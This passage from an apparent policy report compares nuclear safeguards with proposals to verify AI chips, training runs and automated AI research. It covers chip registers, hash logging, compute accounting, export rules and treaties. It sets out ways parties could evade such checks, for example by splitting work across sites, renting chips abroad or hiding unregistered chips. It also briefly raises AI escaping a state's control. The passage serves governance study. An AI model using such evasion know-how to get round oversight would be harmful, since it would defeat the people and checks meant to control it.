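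The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. A third may also be the wrong figure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs, although the two sources may define these categories differently. Whitfill and Wu are members of Cunningham's team, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

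A limit on chips could also fail if better software kept speeding up research without additional chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so another tripling of efficiency takes another tripling of effort. By their figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests.

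For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort in return, or raise research productivity by about 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent, based on how much AI reportedly speeds up engineers' work. At that rate, 7 points would not quite double research effort, so each round of improvement would help with the next one, but by less and less. The researchers stress that the calculation is rough and think the effect has been getting stronger.

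Tadepalli's result is closer to an even chance. He ran his model many times with different plausible values, and progress accelerated without extra chips or people in 49 percent of the runs. In the model, this acceleration requires AI systems to take over more kinds of research task and to do each task with less compute. If they only become more capable, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute. If they only become more efficient, the tasks that still need people slow overall progress. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the runs. The model covers only the compute for running AI researchers, and including the compute for training and experiments would probably lower the 49 percent.

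OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that limiting one use of compute restrains research much less than limiting the total. After early signs that its new model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, the company required stricter security for work on it. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers found other uses for most of them. The number assigned to other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

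### How fast the compute requirement falls

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, and researchers disagree about how fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of the rate by Ho and colleagues (2024), Whitfill and colleagues (2025), Gundlach and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026). Some cover only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, while others cover the whole process of building a model.

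The last two columns of the table follow from the yearly figures. One shows the fraction of today's compute that the same result would need after three years. The other shows how much research productivity each index point would have to add for Cunningham and colleagues' loop to sustain itself, with their other assumptions unchanged.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Share needed after three years | Gain per point needed |
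|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models (pretraining) | 1.5-fold | 30% | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models (pretraining) | 2.5-fold | 6% | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues (pretraining) | 3-fold | 4% | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues (whole process) | 3.5-fold | 2% | 13% |
| Ho (whole process) | 10-fold | 0.1% | 7% |

The choice of estimate for efficiency growth can reverse the conclusion about the loop. The actual gain of 9 percent per point falls short if efficiency triples every year, but it is more than enough if efficiency grows tenfold. In Tadepalli's model, likewise, progress accelerated in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Better data could narrow the range, but little public information exists on how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024.

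The amount of fissile material needed for a weapon has not fallen anywhere near this quickly. If the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for one weapon fell by two-thirds each year, it would be less than 1 kilogram after three years. A fixed limit on compute would weaken about that fast, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

The decline helps small users less than the averages suggest. Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress for small models than for large ones, so a group with few chips would gain less from each year's improvements. The leading companies also apply the new methods to a growing supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply is growing about 3.3-fold a year. A group with a fixed supply could therefore eventually match older frontier models but would probably stay well behind the current ones.

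How much protection this gives depends on whether an older level of capability is already dangerous. For nuclear weapons it is, because a 1945-type bomb can still destroy a city. Research automation has no agreed danger level, so there is no compute threshold equivalent to the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards.

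## Whether that input could be counted and its use told apart

Nuclear inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies at a power reactor, but at a reprocessing plant they have to measure plutonium in liquids and powders. Inspecting AI chips would require both counting and measuring. Each chip has a serial number, so inspectors could notice if a registered one was missing. But they would have to measure the computing it does, as they do plutonium at a reprocessing plant, and every measurement has some error.

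### Counting the chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could adapt nuclear methods to chips. In its hypothetical agreement, each state declares the location and unique identifier of each of its advanced AI chips to an international body, as well as the machines that make the chips. Owners may keep the chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and scrapping sites, or in transit between them.

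Counting AI chips would start at the factory. Instruments on the production machines would record how many chips they make, and inspectors would compare that number with the materials the factory buys and the goods it ships. Few factories can make these chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch.

At a data centre, inspectors pick identifiers at random from the register and ask the operator to show them those chips. They check each one for tampering and search for unregistered chips, including in rooms that are supposed to contain no chips. Monitoring continues until the chips are destroyed, because an owner could otherwise report them as scrap and keep using them.

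Baker estimated that such inspections would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000, not all of which had advanced AI chips. His cost estimate is loose because he counted anything less than ten times the nuclear cost as roughly similar. The supply of chips has also grown greatly since he made it.

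He found no obvious counterpart to environmental sampling. A data centre leaves no particles behind that could reveal its past computing.

The first inventory would also be difficult, because companies bought large numbers of chips before anyone proposed a register. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest finding these chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. They reject the easier option of registering only new chips. Although new production will soon exceed the existing stock, they argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

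### Checking what the chips did

A register shows who has the chips but not what they use them for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check how chips are used in large training runs.

First, the chip keeps a log. At random times its firmware, the basic software that controls it, copies the model weights in the chip's memory. The firmware then computes a hash of this copy, a short code that practically no other set of weights would produce, and saves the hash for inspectors. The owner keeps the weights themselves, so the log doesn't reveal them.

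Second, the company keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors find a hash, the company must show which run produced it. The inspectors then test whether the recorded training would have produced those weights, without repeating the whole run or seeing the company's data. If the transcript is genuine, they can use it to determine how large the run was and whether it followed the rules.

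Third, governments track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can train a model on chips that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. With Shavit's assumptions, the number of chips they have to check each year is approximately:

checks = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − 0.95 × n / C)

Here p is the desired chance of detecting the run, n is the number of chips the run would occupy for a year, and C is the number of chips the owner has. The 0.95 is the chance that a chip in the run logs at least one hash in a month. The table gives his results for a 90 percent chance of detection.

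| Training run (operations) | H100 chips needed for a year | Checks a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Checks a year if the owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> (PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

(The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. GPT-3 and PaLM are older models from OpenAI and Google.)

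Large runs are easy to catch because they occupy many chips. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations worldwide. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed that there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector made 1,000 checks a year.

Shavit's method is meant to catch a run within a month of its end, by which time the owner may have copied the model. Daley (2026) objects in *Proving the Negative* that detection that late provides information but no warning. Inspectors could look for runs that have reached only a fraction of the limit, as Shavit suggests, but they would then have to check more chips.

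### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Later designs cover more than training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the task as nuclear safeguards do. Inspectors have to check that declared computing is what the owner claims and follows the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared computing at both known and hidden data centres. A strong check on one of these cannot make up for a weak check on another, because an owner who wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check.

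One proposal for known data centres is compute accounting. Inspectors would use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did, then compare this with the total for the declared jobs. Any gap would correspond to material unaccounted for in a nuclear plant. Inspectors could also use security features inside the chips, or devices that record the data passing between them. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence would provide further checks.

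Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use such methods in a much stricter draft agreement. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. (An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a moratorium and borrowed principles from the NPT.) The United States and China would lead the MIRI agreement, and its main limits are:

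- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need approval and monitoring.
- Additional training of an existing model may not exceed 10<sup>23</sup> operations.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These limits are well below current practice. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. Existing models could stay in use.

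The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise make up for the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues think this is practical partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. These measures would be less effective if agents did more of the research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if AI could automate much of AI development, controls would have to cover running models as well as training them, which would be more intrusive. Anthropic's figures for August 2026 suggest that this problem is no longer remote.

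Daley considers a more modest bargain between the United States and China. Each could still carry out large training runs, but would declare them in advance and allow monitoring. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match.

### What exists and what is still on paper

| Nuclear method | Counterpart for AI chips | State of development |
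|---|---|---|
| Counting fuel assemblies | Random checks of registered chips | Proposed, using familiar inspection methods |
| Seals | Chips that run only approved system software, and tamper-proof cases | Versions of the software control exist, but suitable cases still need to be developed |
| Material balance | Comparing declared jobs with readings from power meters and other sensors | Methods and suitable sensors still need to be developed |
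| Environmental samples | No obvious counterpart | None |
| Intelligence and informants | The same | Available, but of uncertain effectiveness |

The most advanced technical component is Confidential Computing, a set of chip features that let two parties use each other's data without seeing it. A company could supply an encrypted model and an inspector could supply encrypted tests. The chip would run a program both had approved and release only the result. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced versions of this technology.

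Britain's AI Security Institute used some of these products in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software group, to run confidential safety tests. The pilot tested one component in practice, but with a company that wanted it to work. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break existing versions, and they wrote in July 2025 that developers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies in their plan. They think it will probably be possible to evade the technical checks until there is substantial progress.

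### One percent of a million chips

The following example is arithmetic and does not describe a real fleet. Suppose an agreement covers one million H100s, and the accounts have an error of 1 percent. Then 10,000 chips could be unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. If training makes use of 40 percent of that, the 10,000 chips together perform:

10,000 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second

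The table shows how long they would take to reach various totals, compared with the 16 chips that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

| Training run | Operations | With 10,000 chips | With 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI threshold for monitoring | 10<sup>22</sup> | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| MIRI threshold for a ban | 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 days | 5 years |
| About the scale of GPT-4 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 months | 100 years |
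| 25 times larger | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 years | 2,500 years |

The acceptable error therefore depends on the rule. An error of 1 percent might be tolerable if the aim is to detect runs of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, since the missing chips would need four years to complete one, which gives inspectors time to find them. The same error would make the MIRI ban impossible to verify, because someone could use the missing chips to break it in three days.

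In principle, a count of registered chips should have no error. The uncertainty comes from unregistered chips and from measuring use. If sensors underestimate the work of a million chips by 1 percent, the owner can hide the work of 10,000 chips without moving any. Baker and colleagues list estimating a cluster's expected output and power use as an unsolved problem, so nobody can yet promise accuracy even to within 1 percent.

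### Why there is no fixed significant quantity

Unlike 8 kilograms of plutonium, a given number of missing chips does not correspond to a fixed capability, because fewer chips can do the same job over a longer time. A thousand missing chips would need about 19 months for the GPT-4-scale run that a larger number could finish in two.

Better algorithms further reduce the number of chips needed. The next table shows how many H100s could match the original GPT-4-scale result in two months if the computing needed falls by a factor of three or ten each year, which are two of the published estimates.

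| Time | Threefold reduction a year | Tenfold reduction a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After one year | 3,300 | 1,000 |
| After two years | 1,100 | 100 |
| After three years | 370 | 10 |

Meanwhile the fleet grows. At 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the total supply, a million H100s would become the equivalent of about 36 million in three years. Finding 370 missing chips among 36 million requires an accuracy of 0.001 percent, compared with 1 percent at the start. The accounts would have to become about ten times as accurate every year to protect against the same capability. The number of inspectors in Shavit's scheme would have to grow at the same rate.

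The MIRI limit of 16 chips has the same problem. If it had to fall by a factor of three each year, it would be below a single H100 after three years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they want to restrict research on algorithms too.

A limit that moves with the largest current runs would last longer, because those runs still use a noticeable share of the world's chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed capability indefinitely. They suggest using verification to oversee the most advanced systems while others prepare defences against capabilities that will later become widespread.

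Governments would still have to decide how large a hidden run they could tolerate. Daley compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. The parties to an AI agreement would have to revisit such a decision repeatedly as algorithms improved.

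### What is visible from outside

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need big buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate the power capacity of the largest ones. Such images can show how big a site is and when it expands, but not which chips are inside or what they are used for.

The chips missing in the worked example would be much less conspicuous. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a million need 1,400 megawatts, as much as some of the old diffusion plants. Ten thousand need 14 megawatts, only a few times the four megawatts that Union Carbide estimated for a small secret centrifuge plant. An owner could also hide a secret data centre among the many ordinary ones, or put unregistered chips in a data centre that inspectors already know about.

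Spreading the chips over ten sites would reduce the power demand at each to 1.4 megawatts. It would also make training less efficient, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data and connections between sites are slower than those within one. To make this tactic harder, the MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they work together on a job, even from different places, and limits their combined memory. But inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were working together.

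Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to the same run. Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as if they had a single owner, which he thinks is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

AI research agents are easier to spread across sites than a training run is. Chips running a finished model need far less communication with one another than chips training one, and agents working on separate tasks can run in different buildings. Training large models is therefore the most visible activity, while much of the automated research could take place at less conspicuous sites.

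### Telling research from ordinary use

Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would still have to find out what each one was doing. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish a training run from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone develops such a method, he would exempt some chips from logging, so his guarantee would cover only the chips the owner let inspectors monitor.

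Training at least changes a model's weights, which inspectors can check. But research agents and services for customers both usually run models that are already trained, and they can use the same weights, chips and type of calculation. Inspectors can measure the uranium-235 in a sample from an enrichment plant without relying on the operator's word, but they cannot tell from a sample taken from a chip whether it is helping an AI researcher or a customer.

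The uses differ in the text the model receives and produces. Inspectors who read that text would see a company's research plans and its customers' private data, and they might still be unsure what the work was for. Many customers use AI models to write software, and some of that software trains other models. A request to fix a bug in training code could come from a hospital, a student or the company's own research staff.

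Confidential Computing could help with the privacy problem, because an approved program would examine the text and report only whether it followed the rules. Baker and colleagues designed their system for rules about measurable properties of models, data and code, and they leave writing good rules to others. "No automated AI research" is not yet such a rule, because someone would first have to define research precisely enough for a program to recognise it.

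Auditors could also check who uses the chips. Outside customers sign contracts and make payments, which auditors could use to estimate how much computing a company keeps for itself. But the company could route its research through a subsidiary, and it can change what its chips do within a week, as OpenAI did after restricting work on Astra. An inspector who came once a month could miss such a change.

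Experiments are a more promising target, because they often involve training and take up much of a research budget. A single experiment may be too small to reach a threshold, but the MIRI draft counts a large series of trials with different training settings as one run. That would cover some research, though not the agents that plan the trials and write the code.

Closer monitoring also reveals more secrets. Daley points out that one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Records that show whether a company obeyed a limit could also show when it runs experiments, or how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. Owners will therefore want to share less, which will leave the other side with more doubt and lead it to ask for more. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail in this situation, because states need close inspections but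 cannot accept them.

Daley wants technical systems that show whether the inspected party is complying without revealing anything else, and that let that party check what information left the building. He says it is conjecture whether such systems can work against a hostile state. His example is a limit on large training runs, which are easier to recognise than the work of research agents.

### Whether nuclear technology had a clearer line

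In *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and that AI has none. They note that a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing, whereas an AI system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Their claim that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose is overstated, since several countries use separated plutonium as reactor fuel.

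Röhrlich, a University of Vienna historian who has written a history of the IAEA, responds to the general argument in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was, and that the thresholds came from political, legal and technical negotiation. She adds that governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

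The nuclear record supports her, since enrichment limits such as the 20 percent line were political choices. But negotiators could express these limits as percentages that inspectors could measure. The size of a training run offers a similar scale for AI, and a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is no more arbitrary than 20 percent enrichment.

No such scale separates AI research from ordinary use. Klyman and Piliero are therefore right that the line is harder to draw for AI, though the nuclear line was less firm than they claim. Negotiators could still agree on a definition, such as one based on who gives an agent its task, but a company could reorganise its work to fit the definition without changing anything an instrument would detect.

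## Whether suppliers and states have reasons to cooperate over AI research

Even a perfect inspection system would need governments willing to use it. Nuclear exporters refused to sell to buyers that rejected safeguards, and the NPT gave states benefits in return for renouncing the bomb. Governments restrict exports of AI chips but have not agreed on any such exchange for AI.

### A few companies and one government

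Nvidia, an American company, designs most advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type. A few governments could therefore set conditions for the whole trade, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group needs consensus among 48 governments.

In practice the United States sets most of the conditions on chip exports. Its rules also cover many foreign-made chips, because their makers rely on American technology. The American government can act faster than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it can also reverse its policy faster, and other suppliers would then have no common control list to follow.

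Nuclear and chip export controls also have different aims. A non-weapon state can qualify for nuclear exports by accepting safeguards and meeting the other conditions. A Chinese company has no equivalent way to qualify for the best chips, because there is no inspectorate that could check its data centres. The chip controls are closer to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. China is the main target of the chip controls, whereas it participates in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as does Russia.

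China is also a potential supplier, though still a weak one. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) puts the 2025 output of Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, at 805,000 chips, well short of domestic demand. By its own schedule, Huawei will not match Nvidia's 2024 H200 chip until the end of 2027. Chinese developers used American hardware for 100 of the 103 models they produced in 2024. The United States can therefore still slow them down by refusing to sell them chips, but refusing also gives China a reason to build its own industry, as India did with reactors after 1974.

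### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting advanced chip exports to China in October 2022, and its policy has changed direction several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. In December 2025 the government allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump said in November 2026 that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept no sales at all, but that China would then make its own.

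An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close a large gap. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries, which gave them the computing power without any chips entering China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.
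- The requirement also applies if a data centre later starts serving such customers with chips it already has.
- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates.)
- The AI Diffusion Rule is gone, including its control on exports of model weights.

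The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the assumptions used earlier for missing chips, a GPT-4-scale training run would take about two years on 750 H100s. The rule adds together data centres that share work, so splitting a large run among them would not avoid it. But research agents can work separately, so a company could run them on a few hundred rented chips at each of several unconnected sites, and the threshold might never apply.

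The rule also relies on companies to check their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters should record how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat missing information as a warning. These checks resemble the end-user checks on dual-use nuclear goods, but no international inspectors visit afterwards. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would be a small step towards the chip register Baker proposed.

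Estimates of how many chips evade the controls are imprecise. AI Frontiers cites reports that smugglers brought tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024. A range that wide would be unacceptable in nuclear accountancy. Even the low end would be enough for a GPT-4-scale training run.

Renting chips abroad may matter as much as smuggling them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. It also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cannot legally go to China. If he is right, the companies may have used smuggled chips or rented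 chips abroad.

### The proposal to treat chips like enriched uranium

The fullest case for copying nuclear controls is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

Under the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any later transfers. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from tamper-evident cameras, and would confirm the disposal of old ones. Unlike uranium, a chip could measure signal delays to detect which country it was in and shut down if it had crossed a border without permission. It could also require regular authorisation to keep running. Hendrycks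 and colleagues present these chip features as a supplement to export controls and do not expect them to stop all smuggling.

The controls target terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China would adopt them too, because neither China nor the United States gains if such groups get dangerous technology. The United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse for the same reason. This seems a sound basis for cooperation, but it would leave both China and the United States free to automate their own AI research.

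Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to restrain the major powers. They fear that fully automated research could condense ten years of progress into one and give a single state lasting dominance, or escape that state's control. Rivals would try to prevent this by hacking the project's data centres or, as a last resort, bombing them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to accept inspections that let rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

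Horowitz and Kahn's objections to the nuclear analogy apply to the chip controls, especially their point that better algorithms get more out of each chip. Hatz reports the political objection that such plans would deepen global inequality by giving a club of advanced states control of the key input. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but this claim is reasonable only for the largest ones.

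Iran's fear that inspections would help an enemy choose targets suggests a more serious problem for the deterrence part. Governments that expect attacks on AI projects have a reason to hide what inspectors need to know, such as where the chips are and which ones do the most important work. An attack could also leave outsiders knowing less about what remained, as it did in Iran.

### What states that abstain would receive

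The NPT could offer civil nuclear technology in return for not building weapons because a country can have nuclear electricity without a bomb. A similar bargain would be harder to make for automated AI research, because the research that might become dangerous also produces better models for medicine, software and other civil uses. A state that gave it up would lose some of the civil benefit too.

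It could still receive the products. Hatz describes two proposals along these lines. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's programme, would have member states regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and limit non-members' access to key inputs. "NPT+", by Emery-Xu and colleagues, would permit a limited spread of advanced AI, with norms for its use and a system for sharing benefits. NPT+ might need less intrusive monitoring.

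Renting out computing power is a more concrete offer. AI Frontiers argues that the United States should rent other countries access to chips in American or allied data centres instead of selling them the hardware. The provider could check its customers, watch for forbidden training runs and cut off anyone who broke the rules. This is similar to selling reactor fuel but not enrichment plants, and it has the same drawback for the buyer, who has to trust that the supply will continue.

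The November rule offers a rougher bargain. When American officials decide on licences, they will consider how well a country enforces its own export controls, and they may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A country that complies has a better chance of buying chips, but it gains no right to buy them.

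China is making a competing offer. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi has promised developing countries help with AI, urged them to use open-source models and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries. A country that can download a capable model has less reason to promise anything in exchange for access to one.

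Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's review, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what would make AI stable.

### Why leading states might refuse inspection

Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm against each other, but they rarely make such agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to the monitoring that an agreement requires. Each state must see enough of the other's activity to know it is complying, but the same information may help a rival plan an attack or prepare a defence. If any monitoring thorough enough to reveal cheating would also expose too much, no agreement is possible,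 even if both sides would prefer one.

In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare," Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring close enough to verify compliance can reveal so much that it threatens a state's security. They find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the Cold War superpowers. By their estimate, these cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. Their theory still allows for agreement, and the superpowers did limit their missiles once satellites could count them without revealing much else.

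AI research is a difficult case for this theory. Unlike a visit to an enrichment plant, an inspection that shows whether a company is automating its research may reveal which methods work, and that information is valuable to competitors and possibly to foreign armed forces. Hatz cites Ding, who studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China and found that more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides, because helping meant revealing sensitive details.

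Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI system inspect the code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied. A human inspector would also remember what he had seen. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the system, and a rival might suspect that the system's makers had built in a way to send information home.

Leading states could still have good reasons to accept some inspection. A government that fears sabotage of its AI projects might want to reassure its rivals, as West Germany did in the 1960s. States might also accept inspection because they fear losing control of an AI system, since a rival's accident would endanger everyone.

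### What the steps of 2026 require

Companies and governments made several commitments in 2026, but few require anyone to do much. The table compares these commitments with the two sets of binding rules.

| Measure | Who has to act | What they have to do | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Damage to their reputation |
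| White House Accord | Six American companies | Set up internal controls and hire an outside auditor | No formal enforcement |
| US-China talks | The two governments | Discuss AI risks | Nothing specified |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Document their models and, for the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
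| US chip rule | Exporters and data centres with covered chips | Obtain a licence for restricted uses | Penalties and loss of supply |

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators and committed his company to them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see much more of its research than a chip count would show. But the companies would be admitting them voluntarily, and these pledges cover only two companies.

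The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Its signatories are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Nvidia supplies chips to the other signatories. A nuclear-style rule would have required it to refuse chips to any company that rejected an audit, but the accord is voluntary.

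The United States and China agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what they would cover or when talks would start. Trump had also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

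The EU has the strongest legal powers over the models themselves. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test general-purpose models and impose fines. The strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. However, the AI Act regulates products and exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company that kept a model purely for its own research might avoid much of the Act.

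In late November, OpenAI suggested something closer to a limit on capabilities, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards before building models that surpass human abilities by more than an agreed margin. UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI* reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September, and that caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors follow the same rules. Nuclear exporters wanted common rules for the same reason in the 1970s, but their governments could refuse export licences, and OpenAI's proposal has no such backing yet.

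### The argument over an IAEA for AI

In 2023 Altman and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, both supported an international AI agency similar to the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023) objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that nuclear weapons need special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can measure. AI is mostly software and has uses throughout society, so they thought it would be difficult or impossible to contain, particularly once developers published their models. They also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do. They preferred staged product approval, like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international body modelled on the UN's climate science panel.

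The best reply to the point about software is to concentrate on chips, as both Baker and Sastry et al. argue. Afina and Lewis themselves accept that developing AI can take supercomputers with tremendous processing power. They also make nuclear detection sound easier than it has been in practice. But the reply works better for large training runs than for research agents or published models.

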